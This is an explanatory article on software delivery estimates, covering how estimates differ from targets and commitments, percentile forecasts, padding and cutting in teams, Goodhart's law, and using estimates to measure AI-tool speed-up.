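# Software delivery estimates: how requested dates become commitments and what a calibrated forecast looks like

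## What is an estimate, and how does it differ from a target and a commitment?

A software delivery estimate is a prediction of how long a piece of software work will take or when the team will finish it. Companies use estimates to decide which projects to start, how many people to put on them and what price to quote a customer. Estimates usually come from expert judgment, as Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2021) note in *Buying time in software development*. Someone who knows the work thinks it over and names a figure.

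A manager often asks an engineer, "When will it be done?" If the engineer answers "the end of March", that may be the date the engineer expects, the date the engineer has gathered that the business would like, or a promise. The manager and the engineer can understand the answer differently.

### Estimate, target, plan and commitment

Most writers on the subject use the definitions in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* (2006), by the software engineer and consultant Steve McConnell. An estimate predicts a project's duration or cost. A target is a statement of a desirable business objective, such as having version 2.1 ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver certain features, at a certain level of quality, by a certain date. *Hacks for engineering estimates* (Shubhro, 2021) lists these three with McConnell's fourth term, a plan, which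 is the set of steps a team intends to take to reach a particular result.

*Software Estimates are not Targets* (Umer, 2016) reproduces a dialogue by McConnell that shows how an estimate, a target, a plan and a commitment differ. An executive asks how long a project will take, and adds that the company needs the software in three months for a trade show. Three months is the target, but the estimate is five. The project lead asks whether the date or the full list of features matters more, rather than agreeing to three months or arguing for five. The executive must have something to show, so the lead starts working out how many of the features will fit into three months. That shortened list is the start of a plan, and any commitment that follows will cover a smaller product than the one estimated.

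Of the four, only the estimate is supposed to be independent of what anyone wants. A target need not be achievable; it "can be wishful thinking", as McConnell told King in *Demystifying software estimation*. A commitment can be earlier or later than the estimate, and people may reasonably bargain over it. McConnell's rule, as quoted by Shubhro, is "you can negotiate the commitment, but don't negotiate the estimate". The estimate is meant to show whether the target is within reach. In a column called *Sitting on the Suitcase*, McConnell (2000) wrote that a project manager can usually close a gap of up to about 20% between target and estimate by adjusting features, schedule or team size. McConnell supported the figure only with personal experience.

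Mike Cohn's *Separate Estimating from Committing* (Mountain Goat Software) uses a family example to show how an honest commitment can be based on an estimate. Cohn asks his daughter when she will be ready to leave swimming practice, and she estimates 5:15. If he had threatened to drive off without her, she might have committed to 5:25 instead, to allow for a long practice or a queue at the showers. She would still expect to be ready at 5:15. The extra ten minutes do no harm in a commitment, but in her estimate they would have been padding, which is time added beyond what the estimator believes the work needs.

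### How loosely people use the word

Few texts keep these meanings apart. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) reviewed eight popular software engineering textbooks and 23 research papers on the accuracy of estimates in real projects. It covered effort, meaning hours worked, rather than calendar time, but the same confusion affects dates. To pass, a text had to make clear whether "effort estimate" meant the most likely effort, the budgeted effort, the price or something else. Three of the 31 texts passed, two of them papers and the other an earlier textbook by McConnell. The reviewers came from a single research group and concede that some of their judgments were subjective, but slightly more lenient judgments would probably not change the overall finding.

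This confusion makes it harder to judge how accurate estimates are. Over two years the same researchers logged projects at a Norwegian software company and asked for the most likely effort on each. In most cases they received something else, typically the most likely effort plus a risk buffer. Projects whose figure was the most likely effort overran it by 11% on average, while those whose figure included a buffer came in 8% under. With the buffers removed, the second group had overrun by about 10%, almost the same as the first, so the difference was not evidence of more cautious estimating or faster work. Changes in the work also distorted the figures. One project's overrun fell from 50% to 10% once the researchers allowed for functionality added during the project.

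A 2003 survey found that Norwegian government projects exceeded their estimated most likely effort by more than private projects did. The country's largest morning newspaper ran a front-page story about yearly overruns of six billion kroner, and members of parliament cited the results as evidence of wasted public money. Both mistook the estimates for budgets, which the survey had not measured. A budget typically includes a buffer on top of the most likely effort, so the true budget overruns were probably much smaller.

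Grimstad and colleagues recommend that companies separate estimating the most likely effort from planning, budgeting and pricing, even assigning these jobs to different people. They also recommend checking that the estimate and the outcome refer to the same work before measuring accuracy.

### Why one date is not enough

They suggest that the confusion arises partly because writers on estimation tend to treat an estimate as a single value, when it is a value together with a probability. Before the work starts, it could finish on many different dates, some more probable than others. The completion distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to all of those dates.

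This distribution is usually lopsided. McConnell explains why in a section of the 2006 book, *1.4 Estimates as Probability Statements*, which a blog reposted in 2009. Good luck can shorten a project only so far, while problems can delay it indefinitely. A job that should take ten weeks can finish fifteen weeks late but not fifteen weeks early. The curve therefore rises steeply over the early dates and falls slowly over the later ones, with a long right tail instead of the symmetry of a bell curve.

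Percentile dates are a convenient way to read such a curve. The P50, or median, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the work has a 50% chance of being complete. The P80 and P90 are the dates with an 80% and a 90% chance. In McConnell's illustration, an estimate given only as "18 weeks" omits the fact that 18 weeks is only 10% likely.

### A ten-week example

Suppose the duration of a piece of work follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The lognormal is a common choice for quantities that cannot fall below zero and whose errors are proportional to their size. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) applies it to activity delays in projects generally. Here it is a convenient assumption, and its fit to software work needs to be checked against the field data.

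Suppose the median is 10 weeks and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration is 0.5. A step of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the duration by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the work has roughly a two-in-three chance of taking between 6.1 and 16.5 weeks. Any percentile date is 10 × e^(0.5z), where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For the P80, z is 0.84, which gives 15.2 weeks. The most likely value, or mode, is 10 × e^(−0.25), and the mean is 10 × e^(0.125).

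| Single number | Weeks | Chance of finishing by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P10 | 5.3 | 10% |
| Most likely (mode) | 7.8 | 31% |
| Median (P50) | 10.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 11.3 | 60% |
| P80 | 15.2 | 80% |
| P90 | 19.0 | 90% |

The second row surprises people because the work has only a 31% chance of finishing by the most likely date. This is because most of the area under the curve lies to the right of its peak. "Most likely" means that the curve is highest at that point, so a finish around 7.8 weeks is more probable than a finish around any other time. Even so, the chance of finishing within half a week of that date, on either side, is only about 9%.

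Two engineers can hold this same belief about the work and still give different estimates because they interpret the manager's question differently. One takes it to mean "what is most likely?" and says eight weeks, while the other takes it to mean "what can I rely on?" and says fifteen. The manager will probably conclude, wrongly, that one of them is an optimist or that the other is slow.

The right number to give depends on the consequences of an error. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, pairs each kind of number with the measure of error it suits. The median gives the smallest expected miss in weeks, and the mean gives the smallest expected squared miss, which counts large errors more heavily. The mode suits someone who only cares whether the estimate lands within some small fixed margin. If each week late is four times as bad as each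 week early, the best single date is the P80. Means can also be added across jobs. Two independent jobs like this one, done one after the other, take 22.7 weeks on average. Adding their medians gives 20 weeks, which the two jobs together will exceed more often than not.

Software professionals do differ in this way. In *Communication of software cost estimates* (2014), Jørgensen paid 42 companies in Eastern Europe and Asia to estimate the same two systems, and asked each how likely the work was to exceed its figure. For the more complex system, 36% of the companies gave a figure they thought they had a more than 80% chance of exceeding. On the ten-week curve, that means less than about 6.6 weeks. Another 13% gave a figure they thought they had at most a 40% chance of exceeding, which on the same curve means about 11 weeks or more.

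In a second study, Jørgensen asked 423 developers what they had meant by the estimates they had just made:

| What the developer meant | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Effort if there are no major problems, or almost none | 37% |
| Most likely effort | 27% |
| Median effort | 5% |
| Effort they were unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Hard to say, or something else | 22% |

The answers varied almost as much among 166 developers at a single company. Some may have been guessing at what they had meant, which Jørgensen says would make the problem worse. Managers also can't count on being told what an estimate means. Although 43% of the developers said they always explain this to the recipient, Jørgensen suspects that some gave the answer they thought was proper. Only six of the 42 companies in the first study had described their estimates well enough for a reader to tell what they meant. In *The world is probabilistic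 and skewed*, Jørgensen argues that a single number is acceptable as long as the person giving it says where it lies on the distribution.

### Ranges, and how to tell whether they are any good

A forecaster can also give a prediction interval, which is a range with a stated probability of containing the actual value. In the ten-week example, 5.3 to 19.0 weeks is an 80% prediction interval, because there is a 10% chance that the work will take less than 5.3 weeks and a 10% chance that it will take more than 19.0. The range is much less useful without the 80%, because the listener cannot tell how likely the work is to run past nineteen weeks.

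No single project can show that such a forecast was wrong, because the forecaster gave even a 21-week outcome a small chance. Testing the forecaster requires the hit rate over many forecasts, which is the share of intervals that contained the actual value, or the share of P80 dates by which the work was complete. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed hit rates. A team whose P80 dates hold about 80 times in 100 is well calibrated at that level. If they hold 50 times in 100, they are really P50 dates, and if they hold 99 times, they allow far more time than a P80 date should.

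A useful forecast must be informative as well as calibrated. Jørgensen gives the example of a company that knows 90% of its projects of a certain type have taken less than 1,000 hours, and uses 1,000 hours as the P90 for every one of them. The company would be right nine times in ten, but its forecasts wouldn't show which projects are large. Being informative broadly means being narrow, so the narrower of two calibrated forecasts is more useful.

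### Why a date is open to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are judged by it. A delivery date is easy to distort because the engineer who supplies it can change it considerably without lying. On the ten-week curve, an engineer who expects trouble for being late can say fifteen weeks, one who expects trouble for sounding slow can say eight, and both can defend their answers as honest readings of the same belief. A date's label can also change. McConnell described in 2000 how targets become commitments, which people later report as "estimates", so a date nobody predicted is recorded as a failed prediction.

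The same people usually have some control over the outcome too. One of the three people who wrote the terminology study had worked as solution architect on a project of about 40 people with a fixed deadline. Changes to one system ran two weeks late and held up everything else. The team still delivered all the functionality on time and on budget by cutting back the testing. Most surveys of estimation accuracy would have recorded no schedule overrun and only a minor error in the effort estimate.

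## How does a requested date turn into a commitment?

An engineer's answer usually passes through several people before anyone outside the team relies on it, and most of those people change it. Matsubara and colleagues observed this at a Brazilian company of more than 100 people that develops software for large telecommunications firms. One of them spent 38 half-days (about 152 hours) there, and sat in on four estimation sessions and 40 daily stand-up meetings between January and March 2020. The group then interviewed eight people at that company and one person at each of four others.

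In the teams the researcher observed, representatives from back-end development, front-end development and testing each estimated their own part of the work. They then agreed on an estimate for the whole team, which the team leader turned into a deadline for the customer.

### From the engineer's guess to the team's figure

In one session, the back end and front end each needed five days, in parallel. The tester asked for four more, two for local testing and two for beta testing, because the change might affect another system. The team leader added this up to nine days and wondered aloud whether that was defensible. The tester offered to cut each round of testing to a day and a half, and the leader replied, "I can defend for eight days!"

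The estimate fell from nine days to eight, although nobody had learned anything new about the task and the tester had not mentioned a quicker way to test. The plan lost a day of testing, and the agreed figure no longer showed that the tester had wanted four days. Matsubara and colleagues report that estimators moved to more optimistic figures when teammates strongly disagreed or when the leader found the total indefensible.

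Nine days may have been too few to begin with. Counting two parallel five-day jobs as five days assumes that both finish on time. If each job independently has a 50% chance of finishing on time, there is only a 25% chance that both will be ready by day five.

The leader had reasons for pushing back. The leader told the researchers that some developers padded their estimates too much, and that a high figure was acceptable if the developer could explain it. The leader also faced a customer who tried to shorten every deadline. But how well a developer defends an estimate is a poor guide to how likely it is to be met. McConnell cites Philip Metzger's old observation that developers are fairly good at estimating but poor at defending their estimates. The hardest estimates to defend are for tasks that look simple from outside but are not.

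### From the team's figure to the customer's

Leaders then add time back to the estimates. One leader adds a day or two to a small task and up to five days to a large one, and more if the estimator is an optimist. The developer may have already padded the estimate. A developer at another company said that when he thinks a job will take one day, he says three. He believes all developers do something similar and that "no one talks about it".

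Leaders often don't tell developers about their own padding either. A developer who estimated five days gets five days, even if the customer was told to expect longer. One reason is that leaders worry people will work more slowly if they know there is spare time.

Suppose the leader who adds a day or two raised the estimate for the eight-day task to ten. The customer suspects that round figures are inflated, so this leader avoids them, and says 17 days when a developer says 15. The eight-day task might therefore go out as eleven. That figure combines a testing estimate cut by a day, a margin chosen from experience and another day added to avoid a round number, although it looks calculated. The customer cannot tell how much of it is work, and the developers don't know what the leader added.

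A margin between an estimate and a commitment is sensible, as in Cohn's example of the swimming practice. The trouble here is that people hide it. They also use it for different things. Matsubara and colleagues found three reasons for padding:

- **Contingency.** The extra time covers things that may go wrong, such as an unfamiliar codebase, a vague requirement or a teammate whose work often comes back with errors.
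- **Other tasks.** The time pays for work that the team could not pad. One leader promised a feature in 30 working days while counting on the padding in other tasks to finish it.
- **Quality.** The time goes into testing, improvements to the system and fixes for known bugs.

When a team uses padding in other tasks' estimates to cover work on the 30-day feature, its records understate the time the feature took and overstate the time the other tasks took. Later forecasts based on those records will be too low for similar features and too high for similar tasks.

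Teams also can't always add extra time where they most need it. The leader who made the 30-day promise gave as examples urgent tasks, tasks the customer has high hopes for, and tasks the company's directors have already promised for a fixed date. Some of these lead to overtime.

Matsubara and colleagues cannot say how common or large these adjustments are across the industry, since most of their material comes from one company. The teams there did recognise the description, and one manager asked the researchers to present the findings on padding to a new team leader as training.

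### From a date field to other people's plans

An estimate tends to lose any remaining vagueness once the team shares it with outsiders. One leader said that a customer who hears "around fifteen days" will assume it is exactly fifteen. A colleague's approximate estimate had already become a commitment that way.

A tracking tool can have the same effect. *What does a date actually mean?*, an essay in the newsletter *The Engineering Manager*, gives an invented example. A team is entering a new feature in its project management tool, which requires a date. Someone guesses "maybe a month?", someone else suggests the end of October, and the team enters 31 October. The team regards this as a guess, but the date field can't show that. Marketing may plan a campaign around the date, sales staff may mention it to customers, and other teams may schedule work that depends on the feature. The team will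 also find it hard to give a vaguer answer later, because people will ask why it knew the exact day before.

Wentworth's *Information vs Assurance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the difference between what the team meant and what the others heard. In contract law, a "representation" is a factual claim with insurance attached. A seller who represents that a house contains no asbestos is liable for the damage if it does. Wentworth thinks people often treat everyday predictions the same way, and calls this assurance.

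In Wentworth's example, a friend asks him what time he is going to a party, and he says probably around nine. That is information, and few people would blame him for turning up at ten. Then the friend asks for a lift. If Wentworth agrees, nine o'clock becomes an assurance. His belief about when he will leave hasn't changed, but the friend is now relying on him and would be let down if he arrived at ten.

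Wentworth at least hears the request for a lift and can refuse. In a company, people may start relying on a date without telling the engineer who gave it. In a comment on Wentworth's post, an engineering manager called Gordon says he told a sales manager that a project would probably be ready next month if things went according to plan. The sales manager sold it to a customer on that basis and was furious when it slipped. Now, when Gordon expects to finish next month, he says the goal is the end of next quarter.

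He can probably keep that promise, and the sales manager can use it. But the sales manager no longer learns that next month is the most likely outcome, so cannot prepare for it.

### Who raises estimates, who lowers them, and why

People deliberately lower estimates as well as pad them. In *Investigating Intentional Distortions in Software Cost Estimation*, Magazinius, Börjesson and Feldt (2011) interviewed 15 people, mostly project or line managers, at six large companies in Sweden. The companies built software into mechanical or electronic products. The estimates concerned cost and effort, but the same pressures apply to dates. Thirteen of the 15 described some distortion, meaning a change that moved the estimate away from the most likely forecast. Eleven had seen people raise estimates on purpose, and ten had seen people lower them.

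| Reason for the change | Direction | Who makes it or presses for it | Interviewees | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To hide other work inside the estimate | Up | Project managers and teams | 6 | 4 |
| To avoid overspending | Up | Project managers | 4 | 3 |
| To protect or add jobs | Up | Line managers | 4 | 3 |
| To get an unwanted feature dropped | Up | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Pressure to deliver for less | Down | Higher management | 7 | 4 |
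| To sell a project or idea | Down | Project managers | 6 | 3 |
| To prepare for a negotiation | Either | Both sides | 6 | 6 |
| To match a known budget | Either | Experienced managers | 3 | 3 |

Some of these reasons reinforce each other. Developers who expect product planners to cut their estimates raise them beforehand, which gives the planners good reason to cut. Low estimates also carry little risk for someone trying to get a project approved. Several interviewees said that a project that runs out of money almost always gets more, so getting it started matters more than its eventual cost.

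The counts show how many people mentioned a reason, not how often it occurs. Interviewees also tended to describe other people's behaviour rather than their own. In *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, Magazinius and Feldt surveyed 48 practitioners at eight companies, who rated how often each practice seemed to occur from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

Expecting the first estimate to match the final result had the highest average score, 3.7. Giving a single number instead of a range scored 3.6. Both practices turn estimates into commitments, and both scored higher than every way of deliberately raising or lowering an estimate. Raising estimates to avoid overspending scored 3.2, ordering estimates that were too low scored 3.0, and raising estimates to protect jobs scored 1.7.

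Agile companies, which plan in short cycles and expect requirements to change, did no better on the first point. They averaged 4.0, compared with 3.2 at companies that plan the whole project in advance. This comparison is weak because 29 of the responses came from one agile contractor, where only 17% of the mailing list replied.

Magazinius and Feldt also interviewed three managers. One worked for a company where overspending was "very damaging for your career", so project managers padded their estimates and spent any large surplus on embellishing the product. Another worked for a contractor whose customers routinely asked for the same product at a lower price. The contractor raised its opening figures in anticipation, but the bargaining still often left projects underestimated. When the customer asked at the end why the project had cost so much, the answer was that "otherwise it would not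 have been accepted".

The third manager said that deliberately raised estimates often turn out to be realistic, perhaps because the first figures were too optimistic. This makes some padding harder to judge. The developer who says three days when he thinks one does so because he knows he is an optimist and lower estimates have got him into trouble, so three days may be closer to an honest forecast than his first thought. People also shift their estimates unintentionally, for instance towards a number they have just heard.

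Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad found these motives around 1990 in a survey of project managers and analysts in the United States. Magazinius and colleagues report 116 responses, while Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* reports 112 from 400 people approached. People who cared most about completing projects within their estimates tended to raise the estimates, especially developers who estimated their own work. People who wanted to complete more projects tended to lower them, especially planners who prepared estimates but did not build the system.

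Lederer and Prasad (1993) also found something that seems to suggest the opposite: estimates were more accurate where performance reviews considered whether people met them. Accountability may have made people estimate more carefully, but they could also have met their estimates by padding them or by dropping features later. We can't tell from the association alone which of these happened.

### When the date comes first

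The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *How I estimate work as a staff software engineer* (2026) that an estimate usually starts with a manager rather than an engineer. The manager comes to the team with a date already in mind, perhaps without admitting it, and the team works out what it can build by then.

Goedecke's example is a chatbot feature that lets users ask questions about a PDF. A team with six months might build a proper upload system, a search index over the document's contents and a way to handle diagrams. If the team had only one day, it might extract the text and paste all of it into the model's input. Both count as "talk with a PDF", so there is no single answer to how long the feature will take. Goedecke therefore finds out what date his managers want before he looks at the code. He then works out which designs could meet it and returns with several plans and the risks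 of each.

Other evidence suggests that dates and budgets are sometimes set before the estimate. Some experienced managers in the Swedish companies asked for the budget and gave it as their estimate. Magazinius and Feldt (2010) had earlier conducted four interviews for *Exploring the Human and Organizational Aspects of Software Cost Estimation*, and one manager told them his superior had ordered him to "estimate a certain amount". But the 48 practitioners rated the frequency of budget-based estimates at only 2.5 on average, midway between "seldom" and "sometimes". Goedecke also makes an exception for parts of a company that senior leaders care little about, where teams may follow the formal process to the letter, so his account probably fits prominent projects better than routine work.

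Goedecke also says that accurate estimates of software projects are impossible because unforeseen work takes up most of the time. But his own method depends on forecasting, since to tell a manager that one plan might take a month and another could meet the deadline, he has to judge how long each would take and how likely it is to go wrong. He can use the requested date to choose which designs to consider, but not to forecast whether any of them will be ready in time. If the date influences that forecast, his managers won't get the warning they need.

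### What an accurate answer can cost

An engineer who gives accurate estimates may look worse than colleagues who give optimistic ones. Suppose two engineers each need eight days for the same kind of task, but one usually says five days and the other says eight. A manager who has learned that "five" means eight may increase both estimates by the same proportion and expect the second engineer to take nearly thirteen days, which makes that engineer seem slow or unwilling to try.

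The results can correct this only if someone compares estimates with outcomes over many tasks and sees that one engineer is accurate and the other is not. The manager hears the disappointing estimate today and may have forgotten it by the time the task finishes, on time, more than a week later.

Requests for a firm promise make things harder, because the date an engineer gives then depends on how sure they need to be before promising. For the ten-week job from the previous section, an engineer who promises only when 98% sure has to name a date 28 weeks away. A colleague with the same beliefs about the job but a lower standard for making promises can say ten weeks and sound far more capable.

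The main evidence for this penalty is engineers' own accounts, and none of the studies described here measured its size. Goedecke reports that when a team gives a long estimate for a project that a vice-president wants, managers either press the team to lower it or give the work to a more compliant team. He also says that if he kept calling projects impossible, his managers would find someone else to do their estimates. Respondents to the Magazinius and Feldt questionnaire disagreed more about whether their companies reward accurate estimates than about any other item, with an average answer of 2.9, close to "sometimes".

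### Why other people need a date

Managers have good reasons to ask for dates. Companies have to book trade show stands and write delivery dates into contracts. Gordon, who is now careful about how he answers such requests, says that a company's entire growth plan may depend on his team finishing by a certain time. Goedecke thinks it is cowardly for engineers to refuse to estimate, because someone with less technical knowledge will then have to do it for them.

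A promise can also affect the work itself, because an engineer who has promised a date may put other tasks aside to meet it. This makes the date more likely to hold, which is useful if it was realistic. If it came from an optimistic guess, the engineer may be able to meet it only by working very long weeks.

Gordon quotes a customer, commenting on another website, who plans finances and staff around a developer's estimate and so expects the developer to stand by it. The customer reasonably says that developers who are unsure should give a range, but would end the contract of one who padded heavily. A developer working for such a customer risks punishment both for being late and for allowing enough time to avoid being late.

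In Wentworth's terms, the customer wants insurance as well as information. That is reasonable, but insuring a delivery date means adding time to it. On the ten-week curve, a manager who wants a date with a 90% chance of holding must accept 19 weeks, nine more than the median. A manager who asks for the median and treats it as a promise has added no extra time, and will be let down half the time.

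## In what sense is this Goodhart's law?

An engineer's private guess about a finishing date is usually useful to a manager. Once the manager starts to reward and punish people for their guesses, people change them, and the manager may know less than before. People usually call this Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about the money supply.

### The original remark and its relatives

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had so far moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted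 on a blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity is real rather than a coincidence, but depends on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Suppose an engineer who says "ten weeks" usually finishes in about ten. That pattern formed when nobody cared much which number the engineer gave, and it may not hold once somebody does.

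Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target may let manipulation pass so that they can claim to have met it. A manager who has already reported a date to the directors likewise has little reason to ask how the team made up a two-week delay.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities. In her next sentence, reproduced in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, Strathern says that the more people expect good examination results, the less the results distinguish one student from another. In the same way, if every team has learned to answer "end of the quarter", the answers no longer separate the easy jobs from the risky ones. Strathern's "target" is any number that people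 have to reach. The measure at risk here is the estimate, because a target in the business sense, such as the date of a trade show, measures nothing and so has no accuracy to lose.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law about social statistics, which arguably came before Goodhart's. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). One of Campbell's examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, including some he had probably not committed, which corrupted both the statistic and the justice system. Strathern's sentence leaves out this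 damage to the process being measured. Pressure on a delivery date can likewise change the software as well as the date, as it did for the team that met its deadline by cutting back the testing.

### Four ways for a date to stop predicting

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For delivery dates, the proxy is the date an engineer quotes, which stands for the date the work will actually finish. The definition fits imperfectly because a manager has two goals, to get the work early and to know when it will arrive, and an action that helps with one can hurt the other.

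**Regressional.** Any estimate is partly truth and partly error. A manager who picks the project with the shortest estimate, or a customer who picks the lowest bid, tends to pick one whose error made it too low, even if everyone is honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest of the four types to correct, because anyone who knows how widely the errors scatter can allow for them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If they have a much longer tail than the goal does, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score can mean a worse result. Software overruns do have a long tail, but the model allows scores of any size and no estimate can be shorter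 than zero, so the result suggests a risk for software estimates but doesn't predict what will happen.

In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, a relationship observed in ordinary conditions may not hold in extreme ones. A company that has often closed gaps of up to 20% between target and estimate, as McConnell thought most could, might conclude that teams always find a way, and then ask for a ten-week job in four weeks. Its experience is not evidence about a cut that deep. On the ten-week curve, the chance of finishing in four weeks is about 3%. The mechanism fits well enough, but the point where cuts become impossible probably varies between projects.

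In the **causal** form, the person using the measure changes it directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. The session at the Brazilian company in which nine days became eight is close to this, because the estimate changed although nobody had found a quicker way to do the work. But unlike altering a grade, bringing a date forward can change the outcome, because people may put other tasks aside and finish sooner. The date may then still be linked to the outcome, but partly by causing it instead of predicting it.

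In the **adversarial** form, people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Padding to escape blame and lowballing to get a project approved are both adversarial in this sense, and they are what most people mean when they apply Goodhart's law to estimates. But "adversarial" is too strong a word for much of this behavior. The developers Matsubara and colleagues interviewed were often padding one promise to the customer so they could keep another, or to leave time for testing.

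### How incentives choose the number

A small model shows how an honest belief turns into a distorted date. Suppose an engineer pays a price b for each week in the quoted duration. The price might be a manager's displeasure, or a greater risk that the project goes to another team. The engineer also pays a price a for each week the work runs past the quote. If the quote is q weeks and the work takes T weeks, the expected cost is

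b × q + a × E[max(T − q, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the engineer thinks could happen.

Adding a week to the quote costs b for certain. It saves a only if the work would still be unfinished at that point, and the chance of that is 1 − F(q), where F(q) is the engineer's honest probability of finishing within q weeks. It pays to keep adding time until the two balance, when b = a × (1 − F(q)). The best quote therefore satisfies

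F(q) = 1 − b/a.

If the penalty for each week late (a) is five times the penalty for each week quoted (b), b/a is 0.2 and the best quote is the P80, which is 15.2 weeks in the ten-week example. If a long quote is nearly as unwelcome as a late delivery, with b/a at 0.7, the best quote is the P30, or 7.7 weeks. If b is at least as large as a, the engineer's best quote is the shortest time anyone will believe. The Swedish project managers who expected a project to get more money whenever it ran out may have been in this position.

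The last column of this table gives the median that an engineer must have in mind to quote 15.2 weeks under each set of incentives, assuming the same spread as in the ten-week example.

| b/a | Percentile quoted | Quote if the median is 10 weeks | Median behind a quote of 15.2 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | P90 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | P80 | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | P50 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.7 | P30 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
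| 0.9 | P10 | 5.3 | 28.9 |

A manager who hears "fifteen weeks" can't tell from the date alone whether the job will take eight weeks and the engineer is frightened, or the job will take more than six months and the engineer is desperate to please. If b/a were the same for everyone and never changed, the manager could find it from the share of past quotes that were met, and correct for it. But it probably differs between engineers and projects, and it changes with the manager's mood.

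No engineer does this calculus, and the real penalties aren't linear. A manager may ignore a delay of two days and be furious about one of two months. But people can distort estimates the way the model describes without lying or even knowing it, because they only have to feel which answer will cause less trouble.

A company can unintentionally shift the penalties by the way it reviews its estimates. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows that grouping forecasts by outcome makes even good ones look biased, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Tichy's example is grocery sales, but a review of late projects has the same flaw. Suppose a company does a hundred jobs like the ten-week one, each with an honest median of ten weeks, and then holds an inquiry into the ten that took longer than 19. All ten estimates will look much too low, even though the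 hundred were right as a set. An engineer who has sat through such an inquiry will probably give a longer estimate next time.

### Padding, cutting and more padding

Managers respond to padding by cutting estimates, which changes the best quote again. Suppose the engineer with b/a at 0.2 wants 15.2 weeks approved, and the manager cuts every request by 20%. The engineer now asks for 19 weeks. Half of these jobs still finish within ten weeks, so the manager sees people asking for almost twice what they need and starts cutting by 40%, and the engineer responds by asking for just over 25 weeks.

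After the padding and the cut, the approved date is back at 15.2 weeks. But if a newcomer who doesn't know to pad asks for 15.2 weeks, the manager cuts it to 9.1, which leaves a 43% chance of finishing on time. If the work then runs late, the newcomer learns to pad. Some developers in the Swedish interviews also padded because they expected cuts.

The same spiral can produce dates that are too early. In *Estimate Inflation*, the software consultant James Shore describes an invented case based on real teams. A team of eight has twelve weeks to build a product and plans one week at a time. Its forecasts depend on its velocity, the points of work it finishes in a week, so a higher velocity means an earlier date. The team has never worked together and guesses a velocity of 13. At that rate, it can safely commit to only the first of the four features its customers need to go to market. The customers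 argue for 32, and the two sides settle on 23, which makes all four features look safe.

In the first week the team records exactly 23 points, which seems to prove the customers right, although a few people suspect that some of the work isn't really done. In the second week the team spends most of its time repairing that work and finishes one new item, worth two points. It doesn't like how this affects the forecast, so it counts half-finished work and records 15. In the third week it finishes three new points and records 17. Its forecast now gives a 90% chance of completing at least 93 points by the deadline. In the fourth week it finishes nothing new, reviews its records and finds that it has been counting the same work twice. The number of points it has a 90% chance of completing drops from 93 to 32.

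As with padding, each side's response makes the other side's behaviour look justified. But nobody in this story pads anything, and the team deceives itself at least as much as it deceives the customers.

The honest recount was also a poor forecast. It gave the team only a 10% chance of reaching 44 points, but the team eventually finished 130 because its velocity rose to 16 once it had cleared the half-done work. After weeks of pressure, the team had no normal weeks to base a forecast on. Shore chose the numbers, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens or how well teams recover.

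### Estimates as a yardstick for AI speed-up

Companies want to know how much faster AI tools make their developers, but software has no standard unit of output to count. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, suggests using the actual/estimate ratio (time taken divided by time estimated), which doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. If a team used to take three times as long as it estimated and now takes one and a half times as long, it has doubled its speed, provided it still estimates the same way.

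That condition is hard to meet, because developers who expect AI to help will give shorter estimates. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand and five with AI, and a developer habitually guesses half the true time. The estimates will be five hours and two and a half, so the ratio of actual to estimated time will be 2 in both cases and won't show the speed-up. Shore's solution is to have developers estimate each task before they know whether they will use AI, and then to decide that at random. The estimate then measures only the task's size. Mixing the two kinds of task over the same period also prevents other changes, such as better contact with the business, from being mistaken for an effect of AI.

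Shore took the design from a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they would do it with AI. On average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%.

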